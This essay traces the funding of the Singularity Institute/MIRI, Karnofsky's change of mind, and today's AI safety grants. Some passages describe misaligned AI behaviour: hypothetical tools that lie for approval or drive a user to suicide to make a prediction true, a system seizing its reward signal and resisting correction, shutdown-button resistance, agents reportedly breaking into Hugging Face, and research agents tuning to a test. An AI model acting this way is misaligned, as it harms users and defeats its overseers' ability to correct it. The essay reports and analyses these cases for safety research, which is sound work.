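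The appeal did not mention that in November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey, had discovered that someone was stealing from the institute. The institute reported losses of $118,803 for the year, more than all the matching money. It hired Willey as chief compliance officer and later promoted her to chief operating officer. The institute may have had legal reasons to say little at first, but a donor deciding in December whether to trust it with unrestricted money would have wanted to know about the theft.

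### Half a million dollars a year

The best account of the institute's finances comes from notes that Karnofsky made when he interviewed its staff in February 2011. Holden Karnofsky had co-founded GiveWell, which looks for charities with strong evidence that they do good, and his readers kept asking him about the institute. The staff gave rough figures, which work out as follows over a year:

| Expense | Approximate cost a year |
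|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | $80,000 |
| Michael Vassar, president | $60,000 |
| Amy Willey, chief operating officer | $50,000 |
| Anna Salamon | $36,000 |
| Visiting Fellows programme | $180,000 |
| Everything else | $94,000 |
| Total | $500,000 |

The fellows came for a few months at a time to work on the institute's problems. They got room and board, and a few also got $1,500 a month. The institute said the programme had almost paid for itself because some fellows became donors.

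The institute received $631,794 in 2009. In the year before the interview it took in between $500,000 and $700,000. Thiel gave $250,000 of that, between a third and a half of the total. If he had stopped, the institute would have had to find other money quickly or let most of its fellows and some of its staff go.

The institute had just gained a second rich supporter. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had joined the donor Edwin Evans in matching up to $125,000 of donations between December 2010 and January 2011. The institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days searching the Bay Area for anyone with a good rebuttal to their arguments and had not found one. Few donors do even that much, but it is weak evidence that the arguments were right, since a few days is not long and hardly anyone had studied them.

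In the interview, a few weeks after the latest campaign ended, Karnofsky asked whether more money would let the institute do much more. The staff replied that they had no immediate plans for it. They were still laying the groundwork for a team that would build a Friendly AI, and such a team might one day cost several million dollars a year. Small donors in 2011 were mostly paying to keep the organisation going in case it was later ready for something larger.

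### Why Tallinn gave

Karnofsky told the staff that a conversation with Tallinn might help change his mind. Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published an edited record of their phone call that May and of the emails that followed. Tallinn said he knew only some of the institute's research. He thought its greatest contribution was pointing out the problem at all, because the AI developers he talked to often weren't aware of it.

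Karnofsky thought research at this stage was like trying to design Facebook before the internet existed. Tallinn answered that he put the probability of dying in an AI disaster in double digits, and that someone with a terminal disease would look for a cure even if it might be too early. He compared the situation to trying to defuse a bomb, and wanted the institute to develop practical tools, such as hidden "tripwires" that would shut an AI down if it began to behave abnormally.

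Dario Amodei, who was also on the call, doubted the comparison. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look so different from what they imagined that the obvious ways to defuse it would be the most likely to set it off. Karnofsky accepted that there was a bomb, but said none of them knew anything about bombs and a bomb squad might be on its way. Tallinn replied that intelligence had already transformed the planet once, so the burden of proof was on anyone who said the institute's work *couldn't* be useful.

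Tallinn's reply doesn't answer Amodei, because the size of a danger is no reason to think that a particular piece of work reduces it. Tallinn made a stronger argument when he said that the world needed many more research groups that cared about safety, since he knew of between two and five. Both of the men who doubted him later went to work at the AI company Anthropic. Amodei runs it, and Karnofsky had joined by the time of 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025).

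### A sceptic who accepted the premises

In a June 2010 blog post for GiveWell (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the discussion. But he did not think the institute was a good place to give money.

He explained why in the 2011 interview. He agreed that an unfriendly AI could end humanity and that a friendly one built first would be an enormous benefit. But in his view the institute had achieved little that many people attempt and most fail to do. It had no patents or commercial products, and its publications were in philosophy. If its staff had rare insight into intelligence, he thought, they should be able to use some of it to make a harmless product such as better speech recognition. That would earn money and prestige and test whether the insight was real.

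The staff replied that publishing useful ideas about AGI could help someone build an unfriendly one first. This fear is reasonable, but it left outsiders with almost no evidence for judging the institute, because a group with dangerous insights would publish as little as a group with none. The institute told Karnofsky that it was trying to persuade him in other ways, including by publishing more papers in academic journals. Vassar also wanted to assemble a panel of experts to assess the evidence on subjects like diet and nutrition, partly to show that his circle was good at thinking. Both sides rejected Pascal's mugging as a reason to give to the institute.

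In May 2012 Karnofsky published a much longer critique explaining why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He now objected to its ideas as well as its team.

Karnofsky began by supposing that the institute had built a superintelligence and had a formal argument that it was Friendly, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked. He thought that the chance of disaster when the institute turned it on was still above 90%, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test and correct them. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the number. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant, since other advances would probably have changed the world beyond recognition before AGI arrived.

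If both estimates were right, the chance that the distinction mattered and that the institute's approach worked was below 1%. In Salamon's calculation, the corresponding chance, that people would manage to build safeguards because of current work, was 12%. Both figures rested mostly on judgment, but they show how much two people who took the danger seriously could disagree.

Karnofsky was harsher about the organisation. He said it had few impressive endorsements, its staff overrated their own rationality, and it had never given a satisfactory public account of the theft. He had heard Thiel and Kurzweil speak at the Summits and suspected that neither agreed with the institute's central claims; Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later grants rather than give it to the institute, partly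 because this would give the institute a reason to improve.

Luke Muehlhauser, who had arrived as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director that November, agreed with much of this. The institute had made basic mistakes, he wrote, and he had often fixed them by reading what experts recommended and then doing it. When he phoned the institute's official advisers, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He defended the years of conferences and essays, arguing that a research team needed several million dollars a year and very good mathematicians, and that the institute had to build a community before it could find either. He thought it would be a mistake to withhold money from the institute just as it was improving.

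Yudkowsky pointed out that the institute survived long enough to hire Muehlhauser only because donors kept giving while it was badly run, and that they gave enough for it to take a chance on him. This is a fair argument for unrestricted donations, though funding a badly run institute until it finds a good manager is expensive.

### Tools and agents

The objection that caused the most argument was that the institute was trying to make the wrong kind of AI safe. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out the best route and shows it to the driver but does not drive the car. He imagined an AGI that worked the same way:

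1. It calculates which action would best achieve some goal, given everything it knows.
2. It shows the user that action, its likely effects and the alternatives.

An agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky thought that a programmer could nearly always choose what the system did after the calculation, so people could have most of the benefits of superintelligence without letting it act. They could even ask such a "tool" how to build a safe agent. By concentrating on Friendly agents, the institute might therefore be encouraging people to build agents, the more dangerous kind of system.

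Yudkowsky replied that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but programmers still have to turn it into a program with some aim. Suppose the aim is accurate prediction. In an example he took from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the AI replies that he will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and kills himself, which makes the prediction correct and ends the disease at no cost. If the aim is instead the user's approval, the AI may tell him something false. Nor can people check every suggestion. The only justification for a Deep Blue chess move was a search through billions of positions, and a biologist might not be able to tell whether a recommended strand of DNA would have the predicted effect. People would need AI safety specialists whichever kind of AI they built.

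Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser also argued that people would not stop at building tools. A car adjusts its brakes in a skid without the driver's approval, because waiting for it would take too long. Muehlhauser wrote that even if the first six teams to reach AGI were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh could still build an agent.

They were right about this. Companies now sell AI systems as agents and let them work for hours at a time, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did much more than make suggestions. Tallinn had come closest to describing how this would happen. He pointed out in an email to Karnofsky that a machine which only answered questions could become an agent if someone connected it to a trivial "master" program that kept asking it what to do next and then did it. Many of today's agents work roughly this way, with a simple program that prompts a language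 model for the next step, carries it out, and gives the model the result. Karnofsky had thought that connecting Google Maps to a car would be "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person", but connecting language models to programs that act on their answers proved both easy and tempting.

Karnofsky was right about some things. For several years people used language models mostly as tools and found them very useful, and AI systems have started to help with safety research, as he suggested. Mathematicians also did not write a formula for human values into the models, so much of the early theory about such formulas has little to do with how companies build AI now. But Karnofsky and the institute both assumed that the makers of an AGI would understand how it worked. Karnofsky told Tallinn that he found it hard to imagine a program learning general intelligence by trial and error, since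 that seemed to require a perfect simulation of the world. Companies avoided this problem by first training models on enormous amounts of human writing. The resulting machines could plan and act, but lacked the transparent reasoning that was supposed to make tools safe.

### What changed Karnofsky's mind

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, explains in unusual detail how he came to think he had been wrong. In 2012 he had reasoned, roughly, that if a topic is important enough, somebody with the right training must be an expert on it. Since the experts on AI were not endorsing the institute's arguments, he concluded that they probably had good counterarguments and weren't bothering to write them down. He guessed that the distinction between tools and agents was one of them.

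He started to doubt this after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Most of their colleagues were uninterested in the danger or afraid of looking unserious, and did not seem to have particular reasons for dismissing it. He also kept talking to the institute, which by then had sold the Summit, taken its new name and turned to mathematical research. In Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he was still asking Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser who did what.

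The largest change came in 2014 with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before it came out and thought it said much the same as the institute had been saying for years, only more clearly and carefully. He expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Instead, it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading textbook on AI, agreed that giving machines the right values was a real problem. Karnofsky did not find the published criticisms convincing. He also noticed that none of the AI researchers who criticised the book used his argument about tools.

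He concluded that no academic field was responsible for the question, so he had learned very little from the lack of expert support. This seems correct and is a useful lesson for anyone who funds research on a strange subject, but it does not show that the institute's arguments were right. The good reception of a book is also indirect evidence, and Tallinn had been persuaded four years earlier because he could not find a convincing criticism.

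Karnofsky also gave some technical reasons. After learning more about reinforcement learning, he thought it might be easier to build a good agent with it than a good tool. Systems trained with deep learning, the method behind modern AI, were also much harder to understand than he had hoped. In a shorter summary for Open Philanthropy, he said he had gone from a sceptic of funding this work to an advocate. The change came about eight years after he first heard the arguments. He changed his opinion of the institute's team much less than his opinion of the problem.

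### Musk's $10 million

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new volunteer-run organisation that Tallinn had helped to found, held a conference in Puerto Rico to bring together AI researchers and people worried about AI. Shortly afterwards Elon Musk gave the organisation $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. This was twenty times what the Singularity Institute had spent in a year, and scientists outside its small circle could apply for the money.

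GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) reports that the first round of grants had about $6 million and drew nearly 300 applicants. A panel of experts chose among their proposals. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making project that Karnofsky had started within GiveWell, decided that the panel would have to turn down too many good proposals and added $1,186,000. The round funded 37 projects, for an average of about $194,000 each if all the money was spent.

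The projects were much more varied than anything in the 2009 appeal. Russell and others would study how AI could learn what people want by watching them. A researcher at MIRI would work on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human interests. Others would try to make AI explain its decisions, keep weapons under human control, or manage the economic effects of automation. Applicants did not have to believe in an intelligence explosion. This variety was part of what attracted Open Philanthropy, because nobody could tell which kind of research would matter once AI was far more advanced.

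The programme had faults. On reviewers' advice, the organisers told finalists that they had a better chance if they asked for less than $100,000, and some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew. This may be one reason deep learning got less attention than it deserved. That now looks like the most serious gap, because companies went on to build their most powerful AI with deep learning. The organisers also had to pay out Musk's donation evenly over three years, which made shorter projects hard to fund until Open Philanthropy's money arrived.

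The people who gave out the money often knew the people who received it. Muehlhauser had left MIRI to become an analyst at GiveWell, MIRI's new director shared a house with two GiveWell analysts, and MIRI was among the applicants. GiveWell disclosed all this. Such ties would have been hard to avoid in so small a field, and using an outside panel helped, but they meant that a funder's approval was not entirely independent evidence that the work was good.

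### Open Philanthropy's decision

In 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the risks of AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. He judged them by the three criteria it used for every cause: how important the problem was, how neglected it was, and how much people could do about it.

On importance, he gave at least a 10% chance that "transformative" AI, meaning AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution, would arrive within twenty years. He expected progress in AI to be good on the whole but thought that misuse or a serious accident could cause a global catastrophe. For example, a system that learned to seek a reward might take control of the reward signal and then resist anyone who tried to correct it.

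Karnofsky had asked himself whether he was too late and the risks were no longer neglected, since the events of 2014 and 2015 that convinced him might also have convinced other donors. But only a few organisations were working on the risks, and most had little contact with mainstream AI research. Musk was now giving his attention and much of his money to OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Karnofsky knew of no other private funder as large.

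Karnofsky's main doubt had always been tractability. He had believed that AI would change so much before it became dangerous that early research would be useless. Two things made him less sure. If there was a serious chance of transformative AI within twenty years, it might resemble existing systems closely enough for present research to apply. He had also found specific technical problems that people could start on now. Even if none of that work proved useful, it would train people who could do better work later. Ord had recommended something close to this in 2014. The training argument is the strongest part of Karnofsky's case because it doesn't depend on predicting what AI will look like.

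Open Philanthropy also tried to find people who disagreed. It asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, and 25 accepted. Karnofsky met fewer strong sceptics than he had expected, but a few well-known researchers he thought likely to be sceptical had declined to talk. He worried about spending too much time among people who already agreed with him. He also worried that publicity could lead to bad regulation, and that AI companies might solve the problem without his help.

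Like the institute in 2009, he did not say how much a given sum would lower the risk. Instead, he compared causes with one another and asked whether a donor who could accept frequent failure should take this particular risk. That is a more modest claim than "greater odds of a positive Singularity", and easier to defend. His argument also didn't depend on an intelligence explosion, though he mentioned that sudden progress would make the dangers worse. His 10% looks cautious ten years later, with AI agents already doing much of the work at leading laboratories.

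Open Philanthropy then began to fund MIRI, which Karnofsky had told donors to avoid. In August 2016 it granted MIRI $500,000, despite what it called strong reservations about the technical research it had reviewed. In October 2017 it promised another $3.75 million over three years, for two reasons. It was now funding enough other groups that the grant would not look like a special endorsement of MIRI's approach. And a machine-learning researcher it considered outstanding had written a very positive review of one of MIRI's papers, the kind of evidence Karnofsky had asked for in 2011.

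By then MIRI depended less on any single donor. Its 2017 year-end fundraiser brought in $2.5 million from more than 300 people. The largest gift was $763,970 in cryptocurrency from Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of Ethereum. Several of MIRI's larger donors had first heard of it through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015.

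## What did the early funding achieve?

Nobody can measure whether the Singularity Institute delivered the "greater odds of a positive Singularity" it offered donors in 2009, but its published research is open to anyone, and many of the people it influenced have had public careers.

The institute, later renamed MIRI, spent 2006 to 2012 building communities concerned with existential risk and better reasoning, according to its own account (MIRI, 2024). Muehlhauser said much the same in a 2013 conversation with Karnofsky, which MIRI (2014) published. Technical research became the priority in 2013, with a programme called agent foundations, the mathematics of how an ideal agent should reason and make decisions, including decisions about itself. MIRI's 2025 appeal for donations therefore overstates the early research when it describes technical research as the institute's main focus from 2000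 until about 2022.

### The operating system and the file

A Friendly AI would have to keep its goals while it rewrote itself, and a theorem of logic seems to be an obstacle. A reviewer in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) illustrates the problem with a simple model, an operating system that can rewrite its own code but must never overwrite a certain file. Suppose the system acts only when it can prove, from a fixed set of logical rules T, that the action won't overwrite the file. It is considering an upgrade to a more capable version that follows the same policy.

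1. The old version can't foresee everything the new one will do. It knows only that the new version will prove each action safe before taking it.
2. To approve the upgrade, the old version must therefore prove that whatever T proves safe really is safe.
3. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ is true", T can already prove φ.
4. So the old version can trust the new one's proof about an action only if it could have proved that action safe itself. If it has to check every action in advance, there is little point in a more capable successor.

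Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* explains that they call an agent "tiling" if it can keep producing trustworthy successors, because the pattern repeats.

One way around the obstacle is to give the old version stronger rules than the new one. In 2015, Benja Fallenstein of MIRI and Ramana Kumar did this in HOL, a logic that computers use to check proofs. They measured strength by how many "inaccessible cardinals" the rules assume. These are infinities so large that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist. Any statement that can be proved in the system with n of them is true if n + 1 exist. A program that can approve ten generations of upgrades can then install one that can approve nine, and so on.

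An outside reviewer thought this was the first working demonstration of its kind and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project immediately. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not used it to build a self-updating program, and apparently had not yet written the proof checker such a program would need. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, reported that the follow-up was going slowly because HOL needed work.

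Löb's theorem also helped MIRI with a problem in decision theory. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. Two programs that can read each other's code will both cooperate if each is written to cooperate when it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So "both cooperate" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem it is therefore provable. A program that always betrays can't exploit either of them, because there is no proof that it will cooperate. Andrew Critch of MIRI extended the result to programs with limited time to search for proofs.

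MIRI also worked on how an agent should choose when someone has predicted its choice. MIRI announced that a philosophy journal had accepted a paper on this problem, "Cheating Death in Damascus", by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and Nate Soares, who was MIRI's executive director from 2015 to 2023. These results are interesting mathematics and philosophy, but it is hard to find a use for them in making a modern AI system safe.

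Bill Hibbard objected in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that AI had been succeeding because researchers had moved from logic to statistical learning. He added that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than the probabilities it assumes. Later work supports him in part. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), by Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu, suggests that Löb's theorem may not stop a system from trusting itself if it reasons by rough, revisable arguments instead of proofs. *Understanding Trust* (2025), by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected value can keep their properties. The obstacle MIRI studied may therefore have come largely from its choice to model reasoning as logical proof, though whether an AI's goals survive self-modification remains an open question.

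### The review of 2016

Open Philanthropy found MIRI's research so hard to judge that it organised an unusually thorough review before deciding on a grant. MIRI picked five of its best papers and results from the previous 18 months, favouring work by newer staff at Open Philanthropy's request. The reviewers were eight outside academics, seven of them computer science professors, and four technical advisers: Christiano, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda.

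The reviewers mostly found the work difficult but unimpressive, though Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was a notable exception. Open Philanthropy compared the total to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years. At its 2015 rate of spending, MIRI would have spent about $2.5 million over those 18 months. The five results are a poor return on that spending if donors were paying for the papers themselves, although MIRI also produced other work in that time.

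There was reason to be cautious about this verdict, because MIRI had predicted that reviewers would be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, as they would not have time for enough discussion. The academics also did not see the fifth result, which MIRI had not yet written up. This result, "logical induction", is a way of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone can prove them. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as likely to be a 5 as a 3. The work later earned the enthusiastic review that helped MIRI get its larger 2017 grant.

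Relevance was a more serious problem than quality. The advisers agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years, which now seems to be happening. Soares had replied that he never expected advanced AI to be based on logic. He used logic because it was the best available tool for studying reasoning, and thought that if an ideal method fails, a rough approximation to it will probably fail too. He also thought basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. His case for using logic is reasonable, but his view about influence has held up poorly, since MIRI's research did not divert the industry from deep learning.

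Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It was unsure of its own assessment and wanted more researchers and more variety in a small field. It also credited MIRI with explaining how hard it is to give AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was paying attention, and with inspiring other people to do useful work. But it thought MIRI's undiplomatic writing had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem. The grant was thus partly a reward for MIRI's early work, and Open Philanthropy said it would probably need a stronger case for the research to keep funding it after two or three years.

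### From research to warning

MIRI had already begun to change direction in 2017, when it started a larger, mostly secret programme to find new foundations for AI that would be easier to align. It wanted to avoid building on gradient descent, the method that trains modern AI by adjusting its numerical settings a little at a time. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. He didn't know whether it failed because of the theory, how they had carried it out, or the difficulty of the subject.

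MIRI was spending more than $7 million that year, about fourteen times its budget at the start of the decade. It deserves credit for admitting the failure when it could have gone on asking for money. Because most of the work was secret, outsiders can't tell whether it produced useful partial results or whether a better team would have succeeded.

After three years of looking for alternatives, MIRI announced in January 2024 that it would put policy and communication before research. It thought that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress fast enough to prevent human extinction. GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and politicians and the public had been more willing to listen. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build the legal and technical means to do so later. It admitted that such efforts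 seemed very unlikely to succeed but thought every other plan it knew of was worse. One staff member disagreed, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best and that experimental evidence would persuade officials better than philosophical arguments.

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI also published a draft treaty. MIRI (2025) reported that members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but thought it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

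In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, one employee called agent foundations and the book "slam dunks" and said the research push of 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. Critics asked why MIRI's argument had hardly changed even though AI had turned out so different from what Yudkowsky imagined. MIRI's defenders replied that the danger comes from a powerful system with the wrong goals, however engineers build it. This is a fair defence of the warning but a weaker defence of the research, because a method for making AI safe has to work on the AI that people actually build.

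### Who joined the field

In 2011 Tallinn knew of only two to five research groups that cared about AI safety. Four years later nearly 300 applicants competed for grants funded by Musk, and today every leading AI company has people working on alignment. Burden et al. attribute the growth after 2014 to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and to deep learning, which gave researchers real systems to experiment on. MIRI therefore can't take credit for the whole field, though parts of it are closely connected to MIRI.

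Christiano, for example, was developing mathematics from a MIRI workshop at the time of the 2013 conversation. In 2017 he was the lead author of a paper on learning from human preferences, with Amodei, DeepMind's Shane Legg and others. In their method, people choose the better of two short clips of an AI's behaviour, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the AI is trained to do what that model rates highly. Companies later used versions of this method to turn language models into helpful assistants. Christiano also founded the research group in which METR began.

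While at MIRI, Evan Hubinger helped define "inner alignment", the problem of whether a trained system has the goal that its training rewarded or only behaves as if it did. He now works on alignment at Anthropic, where he and colleagues have studied the problem in experiments on language models. Buck Shlegeris left MIRI and went on to run Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it is misaligned. MIRI helped set up an office that Redwood shared with other groups.

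The links to universities are weaker. Tallinn, who became interested in the subject through the institute's arguments, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, however, had been writing about superintelligence since the 1990s, and his Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which closed in 2024, would probably have existed anyway.

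The early theory has influenced today's alignment methods much less than the early theorists influenced the field. Learning from comparisons, monitoring a model's reasoning, and looking inside its network don't use theorems about self-trust. The early work mainly influences which problems researchers look for. For example, Soares and colleagues showed how hard it is to give an AI a shutdown button, as Burden et al. explain. An AI that values being shut down too little will resist, while one that values it too much will try to make people press the button. An AI designed to be exactly indifferent may take huge risks and count on being shut down if they go badly. Researchers now test language models for resistance to shutdown, though these models were not built from an explicit formula like the AI in the argument.

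In the 2013 conversation, Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could add a friendly design to a finished AI. Steinhardt thought that with more technical work, safety could come later in the process. Companies have since done roughly what Yudkowsky advised against: they train a model on human writing and then shape its behaviour. This has made models far more useful and usually well behaved, which supports Steinhardt's view so far. It is still unclear whether the method will work on a superintelligence, which was Yudkowsky's worry.

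### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some of the people who took the institute's ideas seriously decided to build the technology themselves. Legg and Demis Hassabis both spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, the year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. Hassabis has said that they went hoping to meet Thiel, and that he caught Thiel's interest at a party by talking about chess instead of asking for money. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, and Tallinn invested too. Google bought the company in 2014. Musk, who had also invested, worried about Google controlling such powerful AI, and in 2015 he, Altman and others founded OpenAI partly as a counterweight. Former OpenAI staff, including Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 to put more emphasis on safety.

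The meeting with Thiel is well attested, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Hassabis was already looking for Thiel and might have reached him another way or found another investor. In 2023 Altman suggested that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up artificial general intelligence, by interesting people in it, helping DeepMind get money and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed saying this about one of his fiercest critics, but he was in a position to know what influenced OpenAI's founding.

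In March 2017, Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years, sixty times its first grant to MIRI, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister and shared a house with Amodei and Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy. OpenAI has said that its nonprofit raised about $130 million in total donations, so the grant was nearly a quarter of that. The grant was small compared with the $1 billion that Microsoft invested in 2019.

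Defenders of these decisions reply that AI would have advanced anyway, and over the long run they have a good case. The breakthrough that made neural networks popular in 2012 came from the University of Toronto, and Google researchers invented the transformer. Faster chips were making larger networks possible regardless of who was worried about AI. But without these decisions, the same advances might have come later. OpenAI was unusually willing to bet on larger language models, and the success of ChatGPT in 2022 pushed its competitors to move faster. Even a few more years could matter a great deal if safety research needs the time.

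The other reply is that the funding gave careful people more influence over AI companies than they would otherwise have had. They did gain some, since DeepMind and OpenAI had safety teams early and Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board. But a board seat gave less influence than it had seemed to in 2017. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, staff and investors revolted and he was back within days.

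Safety research can also have both effects. Learning from human preferences made language models less likely to produce harmful answers, and it made them much better products. ChatGPT then attracted more money to AI, but it also helped persuade politicians to listen to warnings about extinction. Adding up these effects would require knowing what would have happened without the early funding, which nobody can observe.

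Some judgments don't depend on that comparison. Donors who paid for a proven design for Friendly AI did not get one, and MIRI agrees. Donors who wanted more people to take the problem seriously got much more for their money, although their gifts were only one of several causes. People who worried about superintelligence also helped start and fund some of the companies now trying to build it.

Whether the donors improved the odds depends partly on how much sooner the early warnings started serious safety research and how far they brought powerful AI forward. Nobody knows either number. If the research started five years sooner and AI came forward by one year, researchers gained four years, but if AI came forward by six years, they lost one.

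## What should money pay for if an intelligence explosion may be near?

In 2011 the Singularity Institute spent about $500,000 a year and had no immediate plans to spend more. Donors now commit more than that to AI safety on an average day, and the largest donor is short of the staff it needs to give the money away.

### How much money there is

*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

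Governments spend much less on alignment research, judging by the British programme. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has raised £27 million for its Alignment Project, partly from foundations and companies, and has announced the first 60 grants. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it said its foundation would commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI, but did not say how much of it would go to safety.

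The AI companies' own safety spending is hard to count. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying and addressing AI risks and informing the public about them. In November the company moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment and related work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). If each employee costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, which is only a guess, the move amounts to over $100 million a year in spending.

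All of this is small compared with investment in AI itself. Chan and colleagues note that the leading AI companies are investing a larger share of American output than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. At their peaks, those two programmes together took roughly 1% of output, which today would be about $300 billion a year, so Coefficient Giving's $1 billion would cover little more than a day.

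The ratio means that donors can't outbid the companies for people or computing power, so they have to find work that the companies don't already fund. It doesn't prove that safety research gets too little money, because most of the investment buys chips and buildings, and a good idea about alignment may need few of either.

### Alignment research by people

Coefficient Giving argues that money given now is worth more than money given in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. At a 3% annual return, $1 million grows to $1.06 million in two years, and a research group that starts hiring two years late probably loses more than 6% of what it could have done. Coefficient Giving also expects many new donors, so money may be less scarce later.

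The funder has therefore started making grants faster. It recently approved $10 million for the Fields Medalist Jacob Tsimerman to found an institute that encourages leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The approval came 12 days after the first conversation. In 2016, one of its staff spent about 100 hours just trying to understand MIRI's research before it made a $500,000 grant. Quick decisions make sense if time is short, since a late grant may achieve nothing, but they also leave less chance to notice that a project is irrelevant.

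The main objection is that human researchers may be too slow. Because researchers duplicate one another's work, ten times as many might make progress only about three times as fast. The AI Futures Project does not think anyone is just a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). If AI automates its own development within that time, even a very well-funded field may not finish soon enough.

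Some grants will also move researchers between employers without adding new ones. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to raise salaries to compete for talent. A researcher who leaves a company's alignment team for an independent group may do much the same work, though with more freedom to criticise the company. The gain is larger if the researcher would otherwise have been making models more capable.

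### Safety research done by AI

If AI can speed up AI research, it might speed up alignment research too. Anthropic tested this in April 2026. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the open problem of how a weak supervisor can train a stronger student.

The problem is a small model of one that people may face, which is how to supervise AI more intelligent than themselves. A small language model played the part of the people, and one eight times its size played the superintelligence. The small model judged which of two chatbot replies was better, making many mistakes, and the large model had to learn the task from those judgments. The score was the "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

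PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (best possible result − teacher's result)

The best possible result here is what the student achieves when trained on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct answers is right 80% of the time, a method that gets the student to 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, shared findings on a forum and copied one another's code. They did worse with a fixed workflow and better when each started from a different, loosely described direction, because otherwise most soon converged on a few ideas.

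One method estimated how likely each of the teacher's judgments was to be wrong by comparing it with what the student already seemed to believe. It then corrected the judgments, retrained the student and repeated the process. This method scored 0.78.

The agents worked several times as many hours as two people could in a week, so the experiment doesn't show that Claude is the better researcher hour for hour. The 0.97 also overstates their success, because they could submit answers as often as they liked and so tune their methods to the test. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, which is better evidence that the improvement was real. A second method worked on mathematics but not on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried the 0.78 method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise.

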